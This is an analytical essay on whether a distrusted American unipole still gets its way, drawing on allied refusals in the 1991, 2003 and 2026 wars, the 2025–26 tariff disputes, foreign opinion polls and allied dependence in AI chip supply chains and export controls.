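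Spain's refusal made American bomber flights longer. According to The Aviationist (2026), planners had reportedly considered Morón for heavy bombers, which could have flown straight down the Mediterranean from there. The bombers went to RAF Fairford in England instead, which added many hours to each flight, whether they flew over France or around Portugal. Spain could not block every route, because international law gives aircraft a right of passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. B-2 bombers from Missouri flew through the strait on their way to Iran, while Spanish air traffic controllers kept other planes out of their way.

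Britain also began by refusing. On 1 March, in a comment republished as RUSI's *Wary of wider conflict, European allies stress they didn't join Iran strikes* (2026), an analyst at the London defence institute said Britain had denied the use of its bases on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, and insisted on more clarity. He thought Britain was also careful not to criticise the United States because it would like to see the Iranian regime gone. By the middle of the month American bombers were operating from Fairford. Iran had by then fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that Britain was helping to defend, which may have made the change easier to justify. Britain's partial reversal meant that Spain's refusal hindered Washington much less. If both countries had kept their bases closed, the United States would have needed a base further away or permission from a government it had not yet asked.

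Later in March more governments refused particular requests. Italy would not let American military aircraft land at Sigonella, in Sicily, on their way to the Middle East. France would not let planes carrying munitions to Israel fly over its territory. According to Axios' *Trump attacks allies, signals Iran war may end without opening Hormuz*, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, raised this with his French counterpart at a G7 meeting, without success. Yet some American bombers apparently flew over France, so France seems to have objected to particular cargoes rather than to the whole campaign. Poland, worried about Russia, said it would keep its Patriot air defence systems at home.

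Middle East Eye's *Go take your oil* (2026) notes that the refusals had spread well beyond the left. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, leads a right-wing government, and Poland has long been among the closest American allies. Ian Lesser of the German Marshall Fund told the outlet that Europeans were being asked to support operations and a strategy that they had "no role in shaping". Ikenberry makes the same complaint about a leader who takes away his partners' voice. But Lesser also said that governments did not want to expose themselves. They feared Iran, rather than Washington, because a country that had helped to bomb Iran might regret it if Iran ended up deciding which ships could use the Strait of Hormuz.

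Tehran encouraged such thinking when its embassy in Madrid said in late March that Iran would be open to a Spanish request for safe passage. The offer came weeks after Spain's decision and so can't have caused it, but it may have influenced governments that were still undecided.

Hormuz was also where Washington most wanted ships. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait, and Iran had closed it to most traffic. Bloomberg Government's *US Allies Wary of Joining Trump's Strait of Hormuz Mission* (2026) reported that on 16 March the EU's foreign ministers declined to extend a naval mission from the Red Sea, Japan said it had no plans to send escorts, and Britain would not commit to a full mission. The ministers said they did not want to escalate the war. These countries had an obvious interest in the oil, so indifference is unlikely to explain their refusal. They seem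 to have judged that joining would be dangerous and that the country that had started the war should deal with the result.

Allies were more willing to help after the fighting ended. Axios reports that when Rubio asked the G7 for ships to police the strait after the war, everyone agreed. In 1991, Japan sent minesweepers to the Gulf only after the ceasefire.

It is unclear how much difference the missing allied ships made. By 31 March Trump was hinting that he might end the war without reopening the strait, and telling allies to "go get your own oil". He settled for the memorandum in June. An allied fleet would have shared the risk and made the mission look less American. But the United States already had the world's strongest navy in the area, and Iran's weapons on shore would have threatened European escorts as much as American ones.

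### Why refusing did not stop the wars

None of these refusals stopped a war, or even delayed one by much. Washington found another base, sent fewer troops, or paid more. How much a refusal mattered depended mainly on whether someone else could supply the same thing. Fairford could substitute for Morón, but no other country could replace Turkey as a route for tanks into northern Iraq, because the other neighbours with suitable borders were Syria and Iran, and so the northern front disappeared. Saudi Arabia in 1990 probably came closest to having a veto, because without its ports and airfields, half a million American troops would have had nowhere adequate to gather.

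Governments often refuse less than they appear to. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Germany and Saudi Arabia needed to be seen to refuse more than they needed to obstruct the war. Germany loudly opposed the invasion but let the United States use German airspace and its bases in Germany throughout, and German soldiers guarded those bases to free Americans for the war. Saudi Arabia kept the ground invasion off its territory but quietly let American commanders run the air war from a Saudi base.

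Allies also refused such requests during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was a rival superpower and they depended on the United States for protection against it. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly every European ally refused to let American planes carrying supplies to Israel land, so the planes used Portugal's base at Lajes in the Azores, which also stayed open in 2026. In 1986 France and Spain closed their airspace to American aircraft flying from England to bomb Libya. Given these precedents, it would be rash to treat the refusals of 2026 as proof that American authority had collapsed.

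Spain faced a similar request in all three wars. In 1991 a Socialist government that could cite a UN mandate allowed B-52s to bomb Iraq from Morón. In 2003 a conservative government supported the invasion without a UN mandate, although the great majority of Spaniards opposed it. In 2026 a Socialist government refused a request that had no mandate. The party in power clearly mattered, but Socialists gave opposite answers in 1991 and 2026, and the mandate is one obvious difference between those years. Kuwait's rescue was also a more popular cause, Trump was a less popular president, and Sánchez relied on partners to his left, so the comparison is at best suggestive evidence that the mandate mattered.

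A cleaner test came after the fall of Baghdad. In July 2003 India declined an American request for a division of troops, saying it could consider one if there were an explicit UN mandate. In October the Security Council authorised a multinational force in Iraq, but India still sent no troops. The insurgency had grown worse and Indian elections were approaching, so the government may have sincerely changed its mind. More likely, it had used the missing mandate as a polite way to refuse something it didn't want to do. A state's appeal to legitimacy is poor evidence of its motives until the obstacle it cites is removed.

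### What a Council vote tells other governments

If legal objections are often excuses, it is odd that American presidents keep going to the UN Security Council. *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (Voeten 2005) offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to respect the Council. Erik Voeten, a political scientist then at George Washington University, argues that governments and citizens who look to the Council generally want political reassurance about what a war will lead to, rather than an independent judgement on whether it is right.

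Governments that live under a single dominant power want to keep cooperating with it, because they benefit, but they also want to stop it from going too far. None of them can do that alone, and they disagree about where "too far" begins. In Voeten's account, a Security Council decision gives them a shared answer. Approval shows everyone that the main powers consider a use of force acceptable, while failure to get approval suggests that it goes too far and that others may be ready to resist.

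An invented example shows why a public answer is worth having. Suppose that ten governments dislike a planned war. Refusing to help is worth 3 to each of them, perhaps in votes at home. The unipole can inflict punishment worth 12 in total, which it divides equally among those that refuse. If n governments refuse, each of them gains

3 − 12/n

A government that refuses alone ends up 9 units worse off. If four refuse together, they neither gain nor lose, and if five or more refuse, each of them gains. A government therefore needs to know what the others will do, which it can't infer from its private opinion of the war. When a draft resolution visibly fails, all ten governments can reach the same conclusion on the same day about what the others will do.

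Sponsors of a draft that everyone knows will fail therefore still have a reason to withdraw it, as they did in March 2003, because a recorded defeat would be a clearer signal than no vote. The account also explains why the bargaining behind Resolution 678 did the resolution so little harm. Washington cut off aid to Yemen after Yemen voted no, and China's foreign minister got a meeting at the White House the day after his country abstained. Such bargaining would discredit a court, but a government that wanted to know whether China would obstruct the war could still learn from the abstention that it would not, whatever China had received in return.

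If Voeten is right, other bodies should sometimes be able to serve the same purpose as the Security Council. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without a Council mandate, because Russia and China would have vetoed one. All nineteen members of the alliance had agreed to the bombing, and allied bases stayed open. When Russia then asked the Council to condemn it, Russia lost by 12 votes to 3. The vote also showed other governments that few of them saw the war as a threat to themselves. This fits Voeten's argument better than the idea that only the Council's formal approval can make a war legitimate.

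Spain's behaviour in 2026 fits his account less well. Spain refused at the start, under an explicit threat and before it could know that anyone would follow. In the example above, an ally that refuses alone does badly. Sánchez must either have valued refusing more than the example assumes, because of his voters or a real belief in the law, or have expected Trump not to carry out the threat. The later refusals by Italy, France and Poland look more like governments emboldened by one another, but by then the war was in its fifth week and fuel prices were rising, which gave them their own reasons to refuse.

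A signal about limits should also lose its value if the state that receives approval then ignores those limits. Something like this happened over Libya. In March 2011 the Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO continued its air campaign until rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi. That October, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning Syria's repression of protesters, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya as the reason not to trust such texts. Russia had an ally to protect in Damascus and might have vetoed the resolution anyway, but NATO's conduct in Libya gave it a much stronger argument for doing so.

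## Whether a distrusted unipole still gets its way

Washington went ahead with all three wars despite the refusals, as sceptics about legitimacy would expect. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth examined the main theories of what might restrain the United States and judged each restraint weak or absent. They accept that legitimacy makes it easier for a hegemon to rule, but they doubt that a unipole usually loses legitimacy when it breaks rules, and they think it can use its power to win back what it does lose.

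Brooks and Wohlforth are arguing against constructivists, scholars such as Finnemore who explain world politics largely through shared beliefs and norms. Some constructivists treat legitimacy as a "structural" constraint, meaning that a unipole faces it whatever it does, because having a single dominant power conflicts with the idea that states should balance one another. Most treat it as "strongly conditional", meaning that a unipole suffers serious harm whenever it breaks important rules. Brooks and Wohlforth call it "weakly conditional" because they think breaking the rules does serious harm only in some circumstances, which a skilful government can often avoid.

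| | A breach costs little when | It costs more when |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Others see a single response to an emergency | It looks like a standing policy |
| The rule broken | States seldom apply it, or it is vague | States apply it constantly, and it is clear and fits other rules |
| Purpose | It starts a new rule that others can use too | Only the unipole gains |
| Result | Others decide that it did them good | It leaves them worse off |
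| Conduct | The unipole consults allies and keeps other rules | It dictates, and breaks other rules at the same time |

In 1945, for example, President Truman claimed the resources of the seabed off the American coast, which international law did not allow. Other coastal states wanted the same right and copied him so quickly that the claim became accepted law in about five years. The invasion of Iraq, by contrast, met nearly every condition in the table that makes breaking a rule more damaging to the state that breaks it. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore think the invasion is weak evidence of how much damage rule-breaking does by itself.

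They also doubt that distrust spreads from one subject to another. European diplomats interviewed in 2003 said that the quarrel over Iraq had not affected their trade talks with the United States. If it had, European exporters would have objected. Governments seem to judge American trade promises by America's record on trade.

The evidence from the International Criminal Court is more mixed. Washington persuaded over 75 countries to promise not to hand Americans over to the court, but about 45 refused, and roughly half of those lost American military aid as a result. Brooks and Wohlforth call this a stalemate. They think it matters most whether other states were leaving the American-led order or building a rival to it, and in 2007 they saw almost no sign of either. The World Trade Organization, for example, had 149 members, and Russia was trying to join. They concede that the United States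 might have got much more cooperation if it had broken fewer rules.

### What the critics can answer

A constructivist can reply that if a unipole must consult its allies, provide benefits and keep most of the rules to retain other states' approval, it is constrained, much as Finnemore argues, even if these things are easy to do.

The strength of this reply depends on how much consultation changes the unipole's policy. A French diplomat told Brooks and Wohlforth that American officials used to come to Paris for long talks about new NATO doctrines that Washington had already settled. The French appreciated the visits, and resented having to read about Bush's doctrine of preventive war on the White House website. If courtesy visits are enough to satisfy other states, legitimacy affects how a unipole treats them more than it affects the unipole's policy.

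Constructivists can also say that 2007 was too early to look for a decline. They expect settled institutions to survive much abuse, and Bruce Cronin, one of the scholars Brooks and Wohlforth criticise, predicted decline only if the hegemon's misconduct "persists over time". But a theory that sets no date for the decline is hard to test, and Schweller made the same complaint about Jervis. Constructivists also disagree about how likely a decline is. Hurd, whose account of legitimacy many of them use, thought a general crisis of legitimacy unlikely.

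Simms (2011), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue about the book, notes that the balancing coalition of Russia and China that people talked about in 1999 never formed. In the same issue, Erik Voeten accepts this and most of the book's other premises, but thinks the book overlooks how unipolarity freed weaker states as well as the United States. With the Soviet Union next door, the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted American missiles in the early 1980s that most Germans wanted to postpone. In 2002, Gerhard Schröder could oppose the Iraq war without worrying about the effect on a superpower struggle.

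On this view, allies may refuse to help a unipole because they have less reason to agree, even if they have no complaint about its right to lead. Voeten also asks why other states would help Washington rewrite the world's rules to suit itself, as Brooks and Wohlforth recommended it do. Many of those states were desperate after 1945, but by the 2000s the Europeans were able to support a criminal court that Washington opposed, and Asian governments had set up their own arrangement for lending to one another in a financial crisis.

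### Tariffs as a test

The tariffs of 2025 and 2026 are a better test of the sceptical case than Iraq was. Brooks and Wohlforth expect legitimacy to matter more in trade than in war, because governments apply trade rules every day and know what they require. The tariffs also meet almost every condition in the table under which a lack of legitimacy should hurt a dominant power. The United States imposed them on friends and rivals alike, with little consultation, and exceeded limits it had accepted at the World Trade Organization. If a unipole can do this and still get what it wants, the sceptics have a strong case.

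| Target | What Washington wanted | What it had by early 2026 | How the target tried to depend on it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Acceptance of a 15 percent tariff, lower European tariffs, $750 billion in energy purchases and $600 billion in investment | No retaliation, but the European tariff cuts were not yet law | Trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur |
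| Japan | $550 billion in investment | First projects, worth about $36 billion, announced | Trade talks with China and South Korea |
| South Korea | $350 billion in investment | A signed agreement, awaiting a law to carry it out | Trade talks with China and Japan |
| Brazil | An end to the case against former president Jair Bolsonaro | A conviction | More sales to other markets, and the Mercosur deal with Europe |
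| Denmark and its supporters | Greenland | Talks, but no territory | European air defences for Denmark, though also more American fighters |

The three successes are largely promises. The European Commission negotiated the EU's deal, but it can't order private companies to buy American gas or build factories in America. Japan said most of its $550 billion would be loans and guarantees. South Korea agreed to pay $200 billion of its total in cash, but no more than $20 billion a year, so the payments would take at least ten years and continue long after Trump leaves office. In January 2026 he threatened to raise the Korean tariff from 15 percent back to 25 because the country's legislature had not yet acted on the deal.

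Walt doubts that the Asian pledges will be paid in full. There is a precedent in the 2020 trade agreement, under which China promised to buy large amounts of American goods but never bought them all. The Trump administration opened an investigation only in October 2025. A government that has signed under pressure has good reason to pay slowly, and the United States must then check dozens of separate bargains. Legitimacy is supposed to reduce this work of enforcement.

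Still, the EU made real concessions. Its market is about as rich as America's, yet it accepted a tariff several times higher than before without imposing one in return. Its leaders agreed for Ukraine's sake, although they had little trust in Trump.

In July 2025 Trump put an extra 40 percent tariff on Brazilian goods to help former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was on trial for plotting a coup. The court still convicted him in September. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became more popular by standing firm, and in November Trump removed the extra tariff from coffee, beef and some other foods, whose prices had risen for American shoppers. Brazil's total exports reached a record that year.

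On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with a 10 percent tariff, rising to 25 percent in June, unless they agreed to an American purchase of Greenland. He withdrew the threat four days later, after talking to NATO's secretary-general, and announced the "framework" of a future deal. By then the EU had a list of American exports worth €93 billion ready for retaliation, and American share prices had fallen sharply. It is hard to say which mattered more. Denmark had turned away from American weapons only in part. In September 2025 it chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, but a month later it decided to buy 16 more F-35s.

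Governments gave or promised Trump money, but Denmark refused to sell him Greenland and Brazil refused to stop a trial he objected to. One explanation is that the norms of sovereignty make some demands unacceptable, whatever a state is offered or threatened with. Another is that a leader who sold Greenland or stopped a trial on foreign orders would lose the next election. Brazil also sold only about an eighth of its exports to the United States, so defiance cost it less than it would have cost Canada or Mexico. We can't tell from these cases how much each explanation matters, but they do show that a unipole may be able to get money from other states without being able to control their other decisions.

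The security dispute over Greenland also hurt cooperation on trade, which is the kind of case Brooks and Wohlforth said they could not find. The European Parliament suspended work on the trade deal because of the threat to Danish territory. Trump had linked security and trade himself by using tariffs to demand land, and the Parliament resumed work on the deal once he backed down. A unipole that keeps its disputes separate might not have this problem.

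The reward for giving in then shrank. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority by imposing tariffs under a declared national emergency, and a temporary global tariff of 10 percent replaced them. Pollard and Carr (2026), in *Trump 2.0 and the unraveling global order*, describe the next round, on 24 July, when the administration put tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 trading partners that supply about 99 percent of American imports, officially because they did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. Separate tariffs on cars and steel had survived the ruling, so Japan and South Korea kept the lower rate on cars that they had negotiated. But much of what governments got for their concessions in 2025 was relief from tariffs that the court struck down anyway, and the governments that made those concessions still faced new tariffs, which makes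 the next American offer worth less.

### Why extraction works for a time

Walt calls these demands predatory hegemony. An ordinary hegemon will accept a deal that helps its partner more than itself, as long as both are better off. A predatory one prefers a deal in which it gains less but its partner loses, even if that partner is an ally.

He expects this to work for a while because dependence takes years to undo. A company that has built its supply chain around American customers can't find new ones in a month, and a country that relies on American troops can't quickly replace them. The hegemon also risks little by making threats. If the target gives in, the hegemon has lost almost nothing, and if the target resists or markets panic, the president can postpone acting on the threat.

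An invented example shows how the limit on extraction changes. Suppose that a weaker state gains V a year from its relationship with the hegemon, would gain A from its next best option, and faces switching costs equivalent to S a year. It will put up with any annual demand T as long as

T ≤ V − A + S

If V is 100, A is 60 and S is 20, the hegemon can take up to 60. Suppose the state then spends several years finding other customers and suppliers, which raises A to 80 and lowers S to 5. The limit falls to 25, and a hegemon that still demands 50 will lose the relationship. High demands also give the state a reason to look for these alternatives.

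Walt thinks this is already happening. After the American tariff on Indian goods reached 50 percent in August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi went to China for a summit with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Canada aims to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. China could resist directly because it controls most of the world's refined rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. The New Republic's *Donald Trump Has Lit a Global Match* (2026) reports that China withheld them in response to Trump's April 2025 tariffs. Trump later suspended the trade war.

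Walt gives two more reasons, neither related to China. A hegemon that bargains separately with nearly 200 countries will make hasty agreements and struggle to monitor them. A threat to withdraw military protection also eventually stops working, because people stop believing it if the hegemon never acts on it, and a hegemon that does withdraw has nothing left to threaten with.

### Where there is no alternative

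The argument changes if no other power can supply what the hegemon supplies, because A in the example is then only what the weaker state would have if it did without. If that is worth 10, the hegemon can take 90 even when leaving costs nothing. The limit stays at 90 because the weaker state has nobody else to prepare a deal with. A country that alone could make an essential technology would be in the hegemon's position until others learned to make it too. Walt says that predation is "ill suited" to a world of several competing great powers, but this leaves open how well it might suit a world with only one great power.

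One of his own historical examples, the Soviet Union, is discouraging because it dominated its Warsaw Pact allies for more than three decades. They had rich neighbours to the west but could not freely turn to them. Soviet troops crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when each tried to loosen the relationship. Yet the Soviet Union also sold its allies cheap oil for years to keep them stable, and Walt says that in such empires generally, some clients cost more than they pay.

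A hegemon without rivals would still have to spend resources monitoring its followers for hidden shirking, and decide what to do about a state that preferred to go without what it offers. It would lose only the pressure to give its followers a better deal than a rival would. But that pressure is a large part of Walt's case, and possibly most of it.

Even in a world with several great powers, those powers could work together to deny weaker states an alternative. Morten Andersen, a Norwegian scholar quoted by The New Republic, expects Trump to move towards "great power collusion", in which the strongest states cooperate to exploit the weak. A country under pressure from Washington would gain little from turning to Beijing if the two powers had agreed not to take each other's client states.

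States also have better alternatives to the United States on some subjects than on others, and this matters more here than the dispute over whether the world is still unipolar. Japan can sell more cars elsewhere, but it can't turn to China for protection, because China is the country it wants protection from. This may be why the largest pledges came from Japan, South Korea and Europe, which all rely on American forces, while Brazil, which doesn't, refused outright. Denmark also relies on those forces, but it refused to give up territory.

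### Foreign opinion of American leadership

*Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between 8 February and 13 May 2026. In the median country, 23 percent had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, and 37 percent had a favourable opinion of the United States. Only 18 percent approved of his handling of tariffs and 14 percent of his handling of Greenland. Most of the interviews took place after the Iran war began, and in some countries opinion got worse as the war went on.

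The drop in trust is steepest among close partners. In 2022, 83 percent of Canadians called the United States a reliable partner, and in 2026, 35 percent did. The share of Germans who thought the United States considered the interests of countries like theirs fell from 60 percent in 2023 to 23 percent, below the low of 27 percent in Pew's surveys between 2002 and 2007.

Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, use the same survey to compare the two powers. These are the median percentages with a favourable view in the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023:

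| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 54 | 48 | 36 |
| China | 32 | 33 | 38 | 46 |

In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 69 percent called China a reliable partner, and 49 percent said the same of the United States. But a rival great power is a better alternative for countries far from it than for those nearby. People in India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which all have reasons to worry about Chinese power, still preferred the United States. In the Philippines, which has a maritime dispute with China, 81 percent considered the United States reliable, compared with 42 percent for China.

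Much of this could be temporary. Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* finds that opinions of the country are now more closely tied to opinions of its president, so a different president might improve both. In Gallup's surveys of more than a hundred countries, median approval of American leadership fell from 48 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2017, Trump's first year in office, then rose to 45 percent in 2021 under Joe Biden. These polls don't measure whether governments will again make long-term plans that depend on who wins American elections.

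None of these questions measures legitimacy directly, since people can dislike the United States without denying its right to lead. Brooks and Wohlforth raised this objection to the polls of the Bush years, and added that unpopularity does a unipole no harm unless it lasts and governments act on it.

### When opinion changes policy

Goldsmith and Horiuchi tested that last step in *In Search of Soft Power* (2012). "Soft power" is the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for getting what one wants by attraction. The two researchers matched surveys of what people in 58 countries thought of American foreign policy with what those countries' governments did in 2003. They looked at whether each government committed troops to the war in Iraq, what policy it adopted towards the International Criminal Court, and how it voted in the UN General Assembly. They also controlled for hard power factors,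 so as not to credit public opinion with the effects of a government's weakness or dependence.

Foreign opinion had a large effect on other governments' decisions about sending troops to Iraq. Its effects on their policy towards the International Criminal Court and on their UN votes were statistically significant but small. Goldsmith and Horiuchi conclude that foreign opinion matters when ordinary people care about the issue. Voters are much more likely to notice their government sending soldiers to a war than to follow its votes in the General Assembly.

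An earlier study by Peter Katzenstein and Robert Keohane, which Brooks and Wohlforth rely on, found little connection between a country's anti-Americanism and its support for the war. The two results may be compatible. Katzenstein and Keohane studied hostility to the United States, while Goldsmith and Horiuchi used opinions of its foreign policy, and a voter who likes Americans can still oppose an American war. But Goldsmith and Horiuchi's study covers decisions from one unusual year. Leaders also influence voters, so a prime minister who campaigns against a war may create some of the opposition he then appears to obey.

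If the finding holds for trade, a distrusted unipole should do best with demands that voters don't notice or understand. A schedule of investment guarantees fits that description, but the demand for Greenland did not. Tariffs can start out obscure and later draw voters' attention. In Canada they became the main issue of the April 2025 election, which Mark Carney won partly by promising to stand up to Trump.

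## What an AI leader would need from other states

Tariffs hurt other countries because those countries want to sell to Americans. In artificial intelligence, the United States also needs to buy, and some of what it needs comes from only one or two countries. The United States is the closest to being an AI leader, a state whose AI systems are far ahead of every other state's, although Chinese systems may be too close behind for the term to fit exactly. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most advanced AI chips but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and that the United States also imports critical minerals.

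| Input | Who holds it in 2026 | Time to replace | Would money or threats be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands, for the most advanced kind | 10 years or more | Money buys machines, but denying them to a rival takes Dutch help |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips | About 4 years for one plant, far longer for the whole industry | Largely, but new plants also need willing engineers |
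| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea sell about 80 percent | 3 to 5 years | Money mostly is |
| Refined minerals | China processes about 90 percent of rare earths | 3 to 10 years | Money is, until China decides to stop selling |
| Sites and power | Mainly the United States itself, with more in the Gulf | 1 to 4 years | Money is, if the host can protect the site |
| Foreign researchers | China, India and Europe, among others | 5 to 10 years to train | Money helps, threats don't |
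| Paying customers | Europe, Japan and most other rich countries | Varies | Not if customers fear losing the service |
| Enforcement of export controls | Governments of supplier and transit countries | No substitute at foreign borders | Threats can get a law passed, but not a careful search |

The replacement times are rough estimates based on similar projects. They assume that the United States would spend heavily and that other suppliers would keep selling.

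### The hardest inputs to replace

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that supplies EUV machines (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). ASML and its partners worked on the technology for about two decades before chipmakers used it for mass production in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. The United States would start from a better position than China because ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, but the mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany.

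The United States has already begun to replace some foreign chip fabrication with domestic production. TSMC started building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. American subsidies and the threat of tariffs encouraged it to invest, so money and pressure clearly work to some extent. But TSMC also had to bring experienced engineers from Taiwan, and threatening a company doesn't make its engineers want to move there. After immigration officers detained more than 300 South Korean workers at a battery plant under construction in Georgia in September 2025, Hyundai, one of the plant's owners, expected a delay of at least two to three months.

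Foreign researchers are even harder to coerce. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A government can keep such people out or offer them more money, but it can't force them to have good ideas. To work in the United States, they need to believe that they can build a life there, but not that the country has a right to lead the world.

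*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) diagrams how a country's AI capacity grows. A lead in one input doesn't make up for a shortage of another. More chips, for example, add little without electricity and cooling water. The country then has to invest in whatever is scarce, and some inputs take much longer to expand than others. Foreign inputs let it keep growing after its own run out. The model is qualitative, so it can't be used to predict which shortage would come first, but it explains why a supplier of something cheap could hold up a very expensive project.

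### Suppliers that reject American leadership

A state can supply another without accepting its authority. China sells rare earths and permanent magnets to the United States while openly opposing American leadership. According to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*, China accounts for around 60 percent of rare-earth mining, 90 percent of processing and 94 percent of permanent magnet production. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls, and it has suspended its later controls on rare earths only until 10 January 2027. Washington's best protection is to build its own supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price, partly to finance a magnet plant due to open in 2028.

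So an AI leader could depend heavily on other states without needing them to see its rule as legitimate. For most of the goods in the table, a supplier has to want the money more than it wants to hurt the buyer. Besides selling to the leader, followers may refuse to sell to its rivals, at a cost to their own companies, and may look hard for smugglers when nobody is checking. In the earlier model of enforcement, legitimacy was most valuable for these tasks.

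The United States needs other states' help to enforce its export controls on AI chips. A chip may pass through Malaysia or Singapore on its way to a Chinese buyer, and in 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Local customs officers therefore have to do most of the enforcement, unless AI can do it for Washington. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips, and Malaysia began to require permits for exports of such chips that July. Both governments had reasons to please Washington, which was considering tighter limits on chip sales to the region, so these steps are weak evidence that they believed in the American cause.

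### Dutch and Japanese chip controls

The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China at Washington's request since 2019. That year, after months of American lobbying, it let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker lapse. In October 2022 the United States put broad controls on its own makers of chip equipment, and by January 2023 it had persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to match them. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect that July, and the Dutch controls on ASML's better non-EUV machines followed in September.

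China used the delay to stock up on chipmaking equipment. Its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. Much of this came from a backlog of older orders, and many of the machines would have been legal under any of the rules. But a committee of the US House of Representatives found in October 2025 that Chinese firms had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest makers in 2024, partly because the American, Dutch and Japanese rules still differed. Slow or partial alignment therefore weakened the controls, and it also caused American equipment makers to lose Chinese customers to foreign competitors.

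Washington could have tried to do without the agreement. Under its "foreign direct product" rule, it claims authority over goods that foreigners make with American technology, and ASML's machines contain a good deal of it. It has mostly used this claim as a threat. In December 2024 it extended the rule to more chip equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. The same year, the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older ASML machines that Washington had begun to control directly. This had little practical effect on China, but it meant that ASML had to seek permission from the Dutch government instead of Washington, which evidently mattered to the Dutch.

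A bipartisan bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further by barring ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, which would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's total sales in 2025 were about €33 billion. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington imposed its own. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government told Politico in November 2026 that this was unacceptable between partners. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that his country "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

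His objection is partly about money and partly about who decides. The two are hard to separate, since a government defending a big company's sales will naturally talk about sovereignty. But the Dutch had already accepted costly controls that they could present as their own. Washington probably weakened its case in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The United States was then asking an ally's company to give up Chinese business while taking a share of an American company's sales there.

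If the bill passed, the threat behind it would probably succeed in limiting sales of new machines, because ASML can't quickly remove American parts from them. But Washington couldn't carry the threat very far. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need ASML's machines, so cutting the company off from American parts would damage the supply of chips on which the American lead depends. A threat also wouldn't make Dutch officials search harder for spare parts hidden in other shipments, or watch more closely for former ASML engineers who go to work in China. Throughout the quarrel, ASML has kept supplying the American side, and the Dutch government has disputed Washington's right to control Dutch exports but hasn't withheld them in retaliation.

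Japan has been quieter, perhaps because it needs American protection from China more than the Netherlands does. It also faces a greater risk of Chinese retaliation. A state that follows the leader may lose access to Chinese minerals, and the leader then has to compensate it, protect it, or rely on it to believe that the policy is right.

### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips, and to depend less on China. It had 24 members by late June 2026, and 35 countries had endorsed a separate statement on AI, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Among the members, the Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes memory chips, the Gulf states have energy and money, and Australia has minerals.

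American officials have given more than one reason to join Pax Silica. When India signed in February 2026, the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said the coalition was about whether "free societies" would control the most important parts of the world economy, as Telegraph India's *India joins US-led Pax Silica club* reports. By June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the project, was telling reporters that members put shared supply chains ahead of shared ideologies, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Helberg's appeal to common interest fits the membership better, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which had joined before India, are monarchies without competitive national elections.

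Washington has also offered incentives. Helberg cited $50 million in aid for Panama to run an AI logistics platform, and the United States plans an economic security zone of about 16 square kilometres in the Philippines, its first infrastructure project under the pact, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Decode39's *Why Europe is joining Pax Silica* describes months of American pressure before the European Union joined in June. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France had called the pact an attempt to "colonize Europe". The European Commission replied that the declaration isn't legally binding.

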